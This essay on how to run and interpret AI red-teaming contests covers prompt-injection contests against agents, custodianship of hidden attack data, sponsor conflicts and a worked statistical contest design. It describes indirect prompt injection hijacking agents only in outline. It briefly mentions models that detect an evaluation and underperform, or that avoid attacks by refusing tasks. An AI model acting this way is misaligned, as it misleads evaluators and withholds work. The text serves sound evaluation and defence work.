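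The prize for best single report went to a CSET researcher who showed that OLMo gave legal advice and summarised laws that do not exist. The report first had eight prompts, with statistics on each, and the judges asked for 20. The Allen Institute then added a warning to the model card against relying on OLMo for professional advice. An attack success rate would not have led to that change, because nobody had listed legal advice as a scenario.

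A claim on a model card also provides a specific rate to test. According to the card for the event, for example, the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. If that is true and a participant asks 20 such questions, the chance of four or more failures is only 1.6%, so four failures would be good evidence against the claim. But a participant who tries 30 different topics has a 38% chance of finding at least one with four failures by luck alone. This is adaptive overfitting again, with topics in place of competition entries. The organisers' software recorded every prompt and reply, so participants could not leave out the prompts that the model refused. For a stricter check, the judges could write 20 new prompts on the reported topic and run those.

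Flaw reports also have problems. While judging, the organisers found they had connected OLMo to its safety filter more permissively than they intended, which made jailbreaks easier. Participants did not know this, so some reports described the event's set-up more than the model. What counts as a flaw also depends on how much the developer promises. OLMo's model card was deliberately ambitious, but a developer who promised almost nothing would receive few valid reports.

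OpenAI ran a larger contest of this type on Kaggle from 5 to 26 August 2025, with $500,000 in prizes. Entrants tested gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reports that they could each submit up to five distinct issues, such as deception or sabotage, with a reproducible report for each. Expert judges scored the issues on how severe and broad the harm was, how new the finding was and whether it could be reproduced. The contest drew over 5,900 participants, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). Holistic AI, one of the winners, reports that more than 600 teams competed.

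Because the model is public, outsiders can repeat a finding on the same system, which is rarely possible once a company has updated a closed model. Durner, who took part, describes a report that included code and a finding that also held for another OpenAI model, o4-mini. This evidence resembles a transfer test, and it came from one carefully documented report instead of thousands of attempts.

The number of valid reports is a poor measure of a model's safety because it depends on the prizes, the time allowed and the judges' patience. A company choosing between two models would still need to test both on the same scenarios with comparable attackers. If it has already chosen one and wants to know which uses to forbid, a report like the one on legal advice is more useful than a rate of 0.5%.

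## Who holds the hidden material, and what can outsiders conclude?

Outsiders cannot repeat a hidden test the way they can reproduce a documented flaw on a public model. They have to trust the custodian, the party that holds the hidden material and runs the final scoring, to have kept the material from entrants and developers, left it unchanged once results came in, and published even the results it did not like.

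### Two ways to handle the attacks afterwards

Secrecy keeps developers from tuning a model to the test and criminals from copying attacks that work. Gray Swan gives the first reason for its own benchmarks, whose items it keeps private "so they stay out of training data". The argument for releasing the data is that outsiders need it to find mistakes. For example, Gray Swan's first agent contest has two published success rates, 3.5% and 12.7%, and anyone with the records of individual chats could quickly find out why they differ.

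Microsoft chose to release the data from LLMail-Inject, its contest on hijacking an email assistant. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) lists better defences as one aim and presents the data as useful to others as well as Microsoft. Abdelnabi and colleagues then published the contest platform, the code, details of the defences and all 461,640 submissions. Each record gives the time, an anonymous team number, the model and defence under attack, and the stages the attack passed. Outsiders can use these records to recalculate every success rate and check whether a few teams produced most of the successes.

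Outsiders can also check the labels a language model gave to 130,000 of the prompts to sort them by type of attack. The researchers reviewed 200 of these labels and agreed with 198. The true error rate could still be as high as 3.6%, but anyone who doubts the labels can check another 200. The text classifier remains closed because it is a Microsoft product trained on private data. Outsiders can see which emails it caught but not how it classified them.

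For Gray Swan's second agent contest, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues describe a partial release:

- Each partner company gets all the attack data on its own models and on the open-weight models, which anyone can download.
- The UK AI Security Institute and the US government's CAISI get everything.
- The public gets the software for running the scenarios, without the attacks, plus 95 successful attacks on the open model Qwen.
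- Anyone may ask Gray Swan to run a model against its full benchmark of 2,679 attacks.

The 95 public attacks are about 1% of the successes, and Gray Swan chose them because they failed on every closed model. A researcher who reruns them on one of those models should expect a success rate near zero, even if the model is vulnerable to other attacks. Outsiders therefore can't use them to check the published success rates of 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also can't check the total number of attempts behind those rates, because the failed attempts aren't public.

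Abdelnabi and colleagues contrast their release with two other contests on indirect prompt injection. The organisers of one kept the dataset private, and the organisers of the other published only a part they had classed as lower quality.

Some of this caution is justified. Microsoft's attackers tried to make a simulated assistant send an email, usually one with fixed wording. Gray Swan's were hijacking coding, shopping and medical agents built on current commercial models, and publishing a template that works on many of those models would have immediately helped criminals. Microsoft's release also carries some risk, since people can reword its attacks for other purposes.

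An audit could give outsiders some of the benefit of releasing the hidden material without the danger. The two government institutes already hold the full Gray Swan data, but both commented on the contest's scoring and scenarios, and CAISI contributed to the method of analysis, so they would partly be checking their own work. An auditor with no part in the contest would need only a sample. If it rechecked 300 random successes and found all of them genuine, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the successes were false. It would need a separate sample of recorded failures to look for successes that the judge had missed.

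The custodian can also prove that it did not change the test. Before the contest, it adds random text to the file of hidden scenarios and publishes a cryptographic hash of the result, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. Afterwards, the auditor recalculates the code and compares it with the published one. A match shows that the file is unchanged, though it can't show who had already read it.

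No custodian controls all the attacks, because entrants have their own copies. The rules on Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* page required entrants to keep their submissions private only until 30 days after the event.

### How a hidden test becomes training data

A company that receives the attacks on its own models will use them to make the next model more robust, which is why Gray Swan hands them over. The trouble comes when somebody tests the next model on the same attacks. Let $s$ be the share of the benchmark that the company has received, and let $r_{\text{seen}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$ be the success rates on the attacks it has received and on the rest. The published rate is then

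$$s\,r_{\text{seen}}+(1-s)\,r_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose the company has 40% of the attacks, and its new model fails on 1% of those and 10% of the others. The benchmark will show a failure rate of 6.4%. The custodian knows which attacks it gave the company, so it could separately publish $r_{\text{new}}$, the 10% rate on unfamiliar attacks. It should divide the attacks by idea rather than exact wording, because a company that has seen 30 versions of one template has in effect seen the template's other versions too.

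The benchmark is also better hidden from some developers than from others. Partner companies get the attacks on open models, including their competitors' models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta as collaborators on the scenarios, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, whose open models people also attacked.

Testing closed models can also expose hidden material to their developers. If an organiser accesses a model through the developer's servers, those servers process every scenario and attack during the contest. Whether the developer may store and study them depends on its agreement with the organiser. Once a secret scenario has been run on those servers, outsiders can't tell whether it is still secret from the developer.

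Gray Swan also uses techniques from its contests to help train Shade, an automated attack program. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection commissioned Gray Swan to test its open-weight model Beam with Shade, which had up to 200 attempts at each scenario. The tests ran throughout development, so Reflection could see where Beam was failing against Shade long before the final score. It also trained Beam on failures from other rounds of red-teaming. Reflection warns against comparing models on Shade's prompt injection results, because Gray Swan trained that version of Shade against Claude models.

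In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports research in which agents became easier to hijack after training on more injection attacks. Zorz warns that a larger collection of attacks may just repeat the same one.

Gray Swan responds by continuing to run contests. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues aim to hold one every quarter, each with new scenarios and the latest models. Reflection lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August of that year. A company can still train its models on the attacks from one round, but this helps in the next round only if the resistance carries over to new scenarios, which is also what the company's customers want.

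New scenarios from the same authors may still have a lot in common. A developer with data from six rounds could learn the organiser's habits, as the winner of the trojan hunt did.

The attackers change between rounds as well. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the pool of people able and willing to attack frontier models has shrunk as the work has become more technical. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the company's community of about 15,000 would be shrinking without a lot of effort to keep people engaged. If break rates fall from one round to the next, the models may have improved, or the best attackers may have left. Including the same unchanged model in every round would help distinguish these explanations, because better training couldn't cause a lower break rate on that model.

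### Who pays for the contest

On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan launched IPI Black, a contest on indirect prompt injection with new scenarios every week. It offers $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times the prize money of the contest published in March. Kahn reports that the sponsors are Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection, all of which make the kind of models these contests test.

Reflection discusses IPI Black in its report on Beam, under the heading of third-party pre-deployment assurance. The report says only that Beam is taking part in the contest and that Reflection is one of the sponsors, and it gives no results. Entering a contest is not evidence of robustness, so readers can disregard this item until the results are out.

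Gray Swan has several roles. Reflection paid it to test Beam and is helping to fund the prizes in its contest. Gray Swan also holds the hidden material and publishes comparisons of Reflection's competitors. It runs private contests for frontier companies, and participants in those contests sign non-disclosure agreements. It also develops its own protected models under the name Cygnet, and in December 2026 its public tracker added benchmark results for a Cygnet version of Nvidia's Nemotron.

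Gray Swan's *Latest News* page announced two of the companies under test, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as sponsors of the first agent contest. Companies under test also helped design the second contest, which Anthropic proposed. Meta helped develop its scenarios and simulated environments. Some developers therefore knew about material that entrants had not yet seen.

Nobody has shown that a company used this knowledge to prepare its model, and there is no sign of it in the results. Claude and GPT models did well, but when the organisers reran successful attacks, the models from Amazon and Meta were among the more vulnerable. Grok 4 held up about as well as the GPT models, although its developer, xAI, had no named part in the design.

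Gray Swan sells security testing, so it also has a reason to show that models break, and both of its large contests found every model vulnerable. Sponsors' interests seem more likely to affect what the organiser leaves out than how it calculates the results. For example, it might leave out a model that the developer would rather not enter, or a set-up in which the model would do badly. Readers can't detect such omissions by checking the published figures, even if the figures are accurate.

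The best-known dispute over this kind of arrangement concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January 2025, Epoch confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know this. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and admitted that it should have been more open. It also began preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

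The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the public version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have used more computing power in its test, and the two tests used different sets of problems. But outsiders had no good way to tell whether these differences or training on the problems explained the lower score, because OpenAI already had the answers when it reported its record score. A set of problems hidden from OpenAI, the funder, would have settled much of the argument in December.

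Some evaluators now publish their financial ties. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, does so under AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations. Contest organisers could publish the same figures for the companies whose models they test.

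In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 has many loopholes. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and it can't stop an evaluator from softening a result in the hope of being invited back. Bak-Coleman also calls the evaluations "clearly captured", but gaps in a policy can't prove that.

The worry about being invited back only partly applies to contests. Anyone can buy access to a released model, so a company can't easily keep it out of a contest. But Gray Swan asked companies to switch off their filters for the second contest, and an organiser who wants to include an unreleased model depends entirely on its developer.

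### What official rules ask for

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models are expected to carry out adversarial testing. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes the preamble, which allows developers to do this "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". A company could satisfy that wording without involving outsiders.

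The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Signatories promise to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" in addition to their own tests, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

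The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions to the requirement for outside evaluators. A company doesn't need them if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed. If it does use them, it must give them adequate access, which can include the model versions with the fewest safeguards.

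The glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines an independent evaluator as one that has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. The definition sets no limit on fees. A contest organiser that earns 2% of its income from a company would probably qualify and one that earns 60% probably would not, but a regulator would have to judge the cases in between.

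The code also lists "preventing use of test data in training", for example with canary strings, as one way to show that a result is sound. A canary string is a unique piece of text that test creators put in their files so that model developers can find the files and remove them from training data. This works only if developers look for the string, and it doesn't stop a company from deliberately training on a list of attacks it has received.

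Under the code, securely releasing test data and code to the EU's AI Office counts towards the reproducibility requirement. A custodian could therefore keep attacks from the public and still help a company meet it. Gray Swan has a similar arrangement with the British and American institutes, but Dziemian, Lin and colleagues do not list the EU office as a recipient.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) says that testing methods must match the abilities of the people who might misuse a model. A company would struggle to meet that standard with a fixed list of old attacks, and a contest with skilled entrants could help.

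None of these provisions gives contest results a formal role. A company may cite a contest as one of its evaluations, but it would then need to have a detailed description of the method and results ready to give the AI Office on request. The contest's topic also matters because the code deals with systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms tied to the most capable models. A contest on extracting help with chemical weapons fits that scope much better than one on making an assistant hide an email.

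In the United States, CAISI calls red-teaming contests "a valuable tool for improving and assessing the security of frontier models" and suggests that comparing models can help users choose between them. It sets no pass mark and requires nothing of developers. Its British counterpart has sponsored contests and advised on their design, and Gray Swan (2025) announced in April 2025 that both institutes would judge the first agent contest. Judging whether individual attacks succeeded does not certify any model as safe, although the institutes' names may look like an endorsement.

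Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic has begun to give a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its employees. It argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so evaluators should see the secret material and publish their evidence and conclusions. It also says they should hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. The same terms would suit an auditor of contest data.

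### The tested system and the one in use

Customers usually run a model with instructions, tools and filters, and a contest may have tested a different combination. CSET (2025) raises this problem with red-teaming in general, since most exercises test the model apart from the system around it. It also advises readers to treat the results as "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions", because both the model and its safeguards will change.

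Gray Swan's second contest excluded the companies' filters, while its IPI Black contest tests models inside the agent software that companies sell. Fredrikson told Kahn that the public platform offers only versions with guardrails. If break rates turn out lower in IPI Black, the filters alone could explain the difference.

Reflection's tests of 11 open-weight models show how much the text around a prompt injection can matter. Reflection planted the same injection in emails and other content, and ran each model with and without a short instruction to ignore commands in that content.

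| Model | Attack success without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% |

Inkling was the easiest of the 11 models to hijack without the instruction, but GPT-OSS was easier to hijack with it. A customer relying on a contest that tested the models without the instruction could therefore choose the wrong one. Reflection includes the instruction in Mirror, its agent software, but Beam's weights are public, so a customer can run Beam without Mirror.

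The low figures also depend on the attack, which was the same every time. Reflection says they do not measure resistance to attackers who adapt. When Shade attacked Beam, single prompt injections rarely worked, but a persistent search could still break most of the scenarios.

A regulator has a similar problem when deciding which version of a model to ask about. Under the EU code, "model" generally covers the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. A contest will usually test only one of these versions.

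Even when a test is hidden from entrants, the model may detect that it is being tested. The EU code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. If a model behaves more carefully when its input looks like a test, its break rate in a contest will be lower than in real use. The size of this effect in attack contests is unknown, but a simulated inbox full of invented emails may be easy to recognise as a test.

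For a company that already uses a model, a confirmed break is the most useful result. If the contest used the same tools and filters as the company, the company should assume that its own agent is vulnerable. If the contest turned the filters off, the company could ask the custodian to run the successful attacks against its own system. A company still choosing a model can give weight to large differences between models in the same contest if it plans to run them much as the contest did.

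A regulator that distrusts the organiser can still rely on a report of a successful attack, because it can have the attack rerun and see the harmful action for itself. That is enough evidence to demand a fix or an explanation. A low success rate is harder to check, because it depends on who attacked, how hard they tried and what the organiser left out. Before accepting a low rate as evidence of safety, a regulator should want an auditor not funded by the tested company, access to the failed attempts, and proof that the contest tested the version on sale.

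A regulator could also specify the attacker instead of the success rate. The EU code already describes one kind of outside threat to a company's security this way, as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A rule for AI agents might specify the attackers' number, skill, budget and time, and an organiser could then recruit people to match.

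## A worked design for a red-teaming competition

An organiser can draw on all three views of what makes a contest trustworthy by using each phase for a different purpose. The example below tests one claim, that model A resists indirect prompt injection better than model B. Both the models and their results are invented.

| Step | View it satisfies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the claim and the decision rule | Reuse does little harm, since rankings hold up better than scores | The contest can't settle questions that come up later |
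| Freeze both models | Sealed test | The result may cover a version that is soon out of date |
| Publish a fingerprint of the scenarios | Sealed test | Nobody can correct a faulty scenario afterwards |
| Run open practice | Adaptive attackers, and reuse does little harm | The bill for unlimited attempts, and 21 scenarios that are no longer secret |
| Run the scored phase on 84 new scenarios | All three | About 170 days of writing, 50,400 attempts and the prizes |
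| Check the judges by hand | Adaptive attackers, who may have learned to fool a judge | About 60 hours of reading |
| Test a fix on withheld attacks | Sealed test | The developer learns of some weaknesses late |
| Let new attackers try the fixed model | Adaptive attackers | Up to the price of a second scored phase |

Contests that test human oversight of AI agents need the same separation of practice, scored and sealed phases.

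### The claim and the models

"Resists better" could refer to successful attempts, broken scenarios or the attacker's costs, and the choice can change the size of the gap several times over. The organiser therefore publishes a rule before anyone attacks:

1. A scenario counts as broken if any of three attackers, with 100 attempts each, gets the agent to carry out the harmful action, whether or not the agent tells the user.
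2. A wins if attackers break it in fewer scenarios than B and the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level.
3. A must also complete at least 95% as many ordinary tasks as B, so that it can't win by refusing to act.

If the difference is not significant, the organiser reports that the contest did not establish a difference in security between the models, which is a weaker claim than saying they are equally secure.

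Both models then stay fixed until the end, including their instructions, tools, filters and reasoning settings. With a closed model, the organiser has to rely on the developer for this, but can rerun the same few dozen tasks every day to look for changes. Guaranteeing each attacker a number of completed attempts, instead of a number of days, also prevents an outage from making a model look robust. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues report that in Gray Swan's second agent contest, successful attacks on one model levelled off for a while because the model was unavailable.

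### How many scenarios the claim needs

Suppose the organiser wants to be able to tell a model that attackers break in 20% of scenarios from one that they break in 40%. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If each model faces its own set of independent scenarios, the number needed per model is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

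where $p_1=0.2$, $p_2=0.4$ and $\bar p=0.3$ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The result is 81.1, so the organiser needs 82 scenarios per model. With 37, the number that counted in Gray Swan's contest, the same test would detect the difference only about 47% of the time. Telling 20% from 30% would take 294.

Testing both models on the same scenarios can reduce the number. Some scenarios are easy for attackers whatever the model, and with separate sets one model may get more of these by luck. With a shared set, the organiser can ignore every scenario in which both models broke or both held, and look only at those where the results differ. If $D$ is the share of scenarios with different results and $d$ is the difference between the two break rates, here 0.2, then

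$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{D}+0.84\sqrt{D-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

| Both broken | Only A broken | Only B broken | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 12% | 32% | 84 |
| 12% | 8% | 28% | 69 |
| 15% | 5% | 25% | 57 |
| 20% | 0% | 20% | 37 |

In the first row, whether attackers break one model is unrelated to whether they break the other, so pairing doesn't help. In the last row, attackers break B wherever they break A, and fewer than half as many scenarios are enough. Real models probably fall in between, but the organiser can't know where in advance, so this contest uses 84 scenarios.

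These figures all assume that the scenarios are independent. If the writers produce them in groups of four variants, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the separate-sets design needs 156 scenarios per model instead of 82. If the attackers' budget allows too many attempts, they may break both models in nearly every scenario, leaving little difference to measure, so the organiser should test the budget on a few people beforehand.

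### Sealing the scenarios

The writers prepare 105 scenarios, 21 for practice and 84 for the scored phase. Each scenario needs an ordinary task for the agent, a place where the attacker can insert text, a harmful action and a rule for success. The writers prepare equal numbers of scenarios for agents that use specialised tools, write code or operate a screen. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, who found overall attack success rates of 4.8%, 2.5% and 3.1% in these three settings, plan to balance the number of scenarios across settings better in future contests.

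The custodian then commits to the scenarios by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint:

1. For each scenario $x_i$, the custodian generates a long random text $r_i$ and calculates the code $h_i=H(r_i,x_i)$, where $H$ is a standard hash function such as SHA-256.
2. It joins the 105 codes into one list and calculates a single code for the whole list.
3. It publishes that code, along with similar codes for the judging program and the analysis plan.
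4. After the contest, it can prove that a scenario is the original by releasing $x_i$, $r_i$ and the list.

Without the random text, somebody who guessed the wording of a scenario could confirm the guess by calculating its code. Giving each scenario its own code lets the custodian publish the harmless scenarios and show the dangerous ones only to an auditor. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues used an older hash function, MD5, to remove identical attacks. MD5 is adequate for that but would be a poor choice here, because a dishonest custodian could prepare two different files with the same MD5 code and later reveal whichever suited it.

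The custodian chooses the 21 practice scenarios, seven from each setting, only after publishing the fingerprint. It selects them using a public source of random numbers, such as a lottery draw on a date announced earlier. This stops it from putting the easy scenarios where they would help one model. If a scenario later turns out to be faulty, the custodian can drop it for both models under a rule in the analysis plan, but can't rewrite it.

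### Practice, then a scored phase

Practice lasts four weeks. Anyone can attack both models, under false names, in the 21 practice scenarios as often as they like. This unlimited practice comes before a capped final, as in the 2024 capture-the-flag contest.

The US defence research agency DARPA used a similar sequence in its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out three unscored rounds followed by one scored round on undisclosed software, and requires budgets to be announced at least 30 days before each round. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that the unscored rounds exposed problems on both the organisers' and the teams' side that would otherwise have caused failures in the final. Still, two of the leading systems stopped working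 partway through the final, and the winner built most of its lead after close competitors had failed. Part of the ranking therefore reflected reliability more than skill at finding or repairing flaws.

A red-teaming contest can protect attackers from some accidents of this kind by giving each entry an uncounted trial run. Jiang and colleagues ran every final entry on the development data first, so a program that crashed or ran too long did not use up its team's only scored run.

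For the scored phase, the organiser picks 42 attackers who did well in practice and randomly assigns each of them 12 new scenarios, six with A and six with B. No attacker gets the same scenario with both models, because an attack that worked on one would help them attack the other. Each pairing of a model with a scenario gets three attackers, who make 300 attempts between them. The total is 50,400 attempts, less than a fifth of the number in Gray Swan's second contest. Attackers can't concentrate on the easiest scenarios or abandon a model that is hard to break, so effort is spread much more evenly than in an open contest.

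Fixed assignments also have the drawback that a rare expert who could break A in 30 scenarios never sees most of them. The result therefore applies to three skilled people with 100 attempts each, and a larger crowd would probably break both models more often. The organiser could enter an automated attacker separately, with a token budget. Wallace and colleagues plot the number of successful injections against the attacker's tokens.

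Prizes should keep attackers working after their first success, because testing a fix later requires varied attacks. Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, and anyone who found a shorter one could take over the prize. In this design, a bonus for a new kind of attack would be more useful than one for brevity.

### Checking the judges and applying the rule

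Automatic checks can pass a lot of bad work. Zhang and colleagues had two AI agents repair the flaws from DARPA's final, and people then reviewed the repairs that had passed every automatic test. The reviewers rejected 20 of one agent's 53 repairs and 26 of the other's 57. The review took two person-weeks. Judging whether an agent has sent an email is easier than judging a software repair, so a red-teaming contest should have fewer such errors. However, one false success is enough to mark a whole scenario as broken.

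Suppose the automatic judge counts 19 broken scenarios for A and 38 for B. Two reviewers, who don't know which model produced which attempt, each read one success from each of these 57 pairings, moving to the next success if they reject it. In the other 111 pairings, they each read the five attempts that came closest, such as those where the agent started the harmful action but didn't finish it. That makes about 610 attempts, or roughly 60 hours of work between the two reviewers at three minutes per attempt.

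A random sample of failures would be less useful for finding missed breaks. If 300 random failures contained no errors, up to 1% of the recorded failures could still be successes that the judge missed, which is about 500 attempts here. The organiser needs a random sample only to estimate the judge's error rate.

In this example, the reviewers reject both of the recorded breaks in two of B's scenarios and find one break of A that the judge had missed. The final count is 20 scenarios for A and 36 for B:

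| | B broken | B not broken |
|---|---|---|
| A broken | 14 | 6 |
| A not broken | 22 | 42 |

The results differ in 28 scenarios. If the models were equally robust, each would be equally likely to favour either model, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 6 would occur about 0.4% of the time. The difference in break rates is 19 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 7 to 31. A completes 91% of ordinary tasks and B completes 93%, so A also meets the third condition and wins.

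A company choosing between the two models for similar work has good reason to prefer A. A's 24% break rate deserves much less weight than the comparison, because a different budget or group of attackers would change it.

### Testing a fix on withheld attacks

B's developer will want to fix the model. If it receives all the successful attacks and then reports that none still works, outsiders can't tell whether it has fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked those attacks. The custodian therefore gives the developer 80% of the attacks, keeps the other 20%, and runs both sets on the model before and after the fix.

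The idea goes back to at least 2023. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) announced new AI measures on 4 May of that year. In an online forum discussion of plans for the public to test companies' models, one commenter proposed withholding 10% of the data from the companies and trying those jailbreaks later, much as machine learning researchers hold back test data. The aim was to learn whether the companies' training methods generalise or only fix one example after another. *Legitimising AI Red-Teaming by Public*, a forum post the commenter linked to, goes further, arguing that attackers should be free to keep their methods secret because a company with far more resources can always win by fixing each example it sees. It suggests an independent third party might run the platform.

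Suppose attackers found 500 different successful attacks on B. Splitting them at random between the developer and the held-out set would put near copies of the same attack in both. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues grouped similar successful attacks in their contest and found five templates that worked in at least three scenarios with only small changes. Four of the five each came from a single user. The largest template had 63 versions. A random 80/20 split would send the developer about 50 of them and hold out about 13. Blocking that one template would then stop the held-out versions too, making the fix look more general than it was.

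The custodian should therefore keep all of one participant's attacks on the same side of the split. It also has to keep together all the attacks based on one idea, which form an attack family, because nine users contributed versions of the fifth template. Linking texts with a high similarity score, as Dziemian, Lin and colleagues did, gives a first list of families. Someone then has to read the attacks, since two people can express the same idea in very different words.

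These two requirements may conflict if a few busy participants use almost every family. In that case, the custodian can choose the withheld participants first, then remove from the developer's set any attack in a family those participants used. The removed attacks go in neither set, so the developer gets somewhat less than 80%.

The run before the fix is essential because many successful attacks fail on a second try even when nobody has changed the model. Suppose that both sets work 60% of the time before the fix, and that the developer's set works 3% of the time afterwards. The withheld set shows how much of the improvement carried over:

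$$\text{carry-over}=\frac{1-W_{\text{after}}/W_{\text{before}}}{1-G_{\text{after}}/G_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $G$ is the success rate of the attacks given to the developer and $W$ is that of the withheld ones.

| Given attacks after the fix | Withheld attacks after the fix | Carry-over | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 54% | 11% | The developer blocked the attacks it had seen and little else |
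| 3% | 30% | 53% | The fix covers some related attacks |
| 3% | 6% | 95% | The fix works against most attacks of the kinds found in the contest |

The custodian also has to repeat the ordinary tasks, since a model that ignores all its emails would get the best result in the table.

Withholding 20% of the attacks instead of 10% makes the result much clearer. If the 100 withheld attacks belong to ten equal families, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 18 independent attacks. A measured rate of 30% then has a margin of error of 21 percentage points, just narrow enough to exclude both 6% and 54%. With 10% withheld, the margin would be 30 points, and the three outcomes would be hard to tell apart.

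*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of the gap to expect. The researchers trained a filter on one example of each of six types of jailbreak, plus many similar attacks written by a language model. Averaged over three models that are now old, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new attacks of the same types and by 93.6% on altered versions. The remaining share of the original success rate was therefore 16 times as large for the altered versions (6.4% against 0.4%). The researchers derived these versions from the six known types, so attacks from unfamiliar families could well succeed more often.

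Results from software repair are less encouraging. *P2Patch* (2026) reports that an AI agent found another way to exploit the same flaw in 41 of 101 runs, even though the repair had blocked the original attack. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), at least one other tested attack still worked in 92 of 524 test intervals (18%) after the defender had stopped the first one. Many of those intervals come from the same sessions, so this percentage is only a rough guide.

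DARPA's contest is the closest precedent for the withheld set. In the semifinal, teams had to submit repairs for flaws they found themselves. In the final, a repair counted only if it stopped every collected attack on the flaw, including those from rival teams and the organisers. Zhang and colleagues report that the share of accurate repairs ranged from 23% to 100% across teams, but the lowest figures partly reflect bursts of invalid submissions on one or two pieces of software. These figures don't measure how well repairs generalised. Attacks in DARPA's contest also had to work reliably, which avoids the need for repeated runs before and after a fix.

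No known contest on AI models has withheld successful attacks from a developer and rerun them after a fix, so organisers should treat this step as untried. If B runs on its developer's servers, the developer may already have records of the withheld attacks. The developer would then have to agree to delete them, or the custodian would have to run a copy of the model on its own machines. Participants would have to keep their attacks private until the second run. The custodian can use the withheld set only once, because reusing it could let the developer tune the model to it.

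The most serious drawback is that B's users remain exposed to weaknesses that the custodian knows about and the developer doesn't. The custodian could limit this exposure by giving the developer everything after a deadline of perhaps 60 days, and by disclosing any attack to the developer immediately if criminals start using it.

The withheld attacks are also older than the fix, so they can't show what an attacker would do after studying it. In one round described in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, the attacker read a repair that had just stopped its first attack, then found a way around it. The organiser can therefore invite new attackers to try the original and the fixed B, under false names and with equal budgets. Measuring the improvement as precisely as the original contest measured the gap between A and B would take about as many scenarios and attempts as the scored phase.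 Ten attackers working for a week would cost far less and might still break the fixed model, but their results could not show how much the fix had lowered its break rate.
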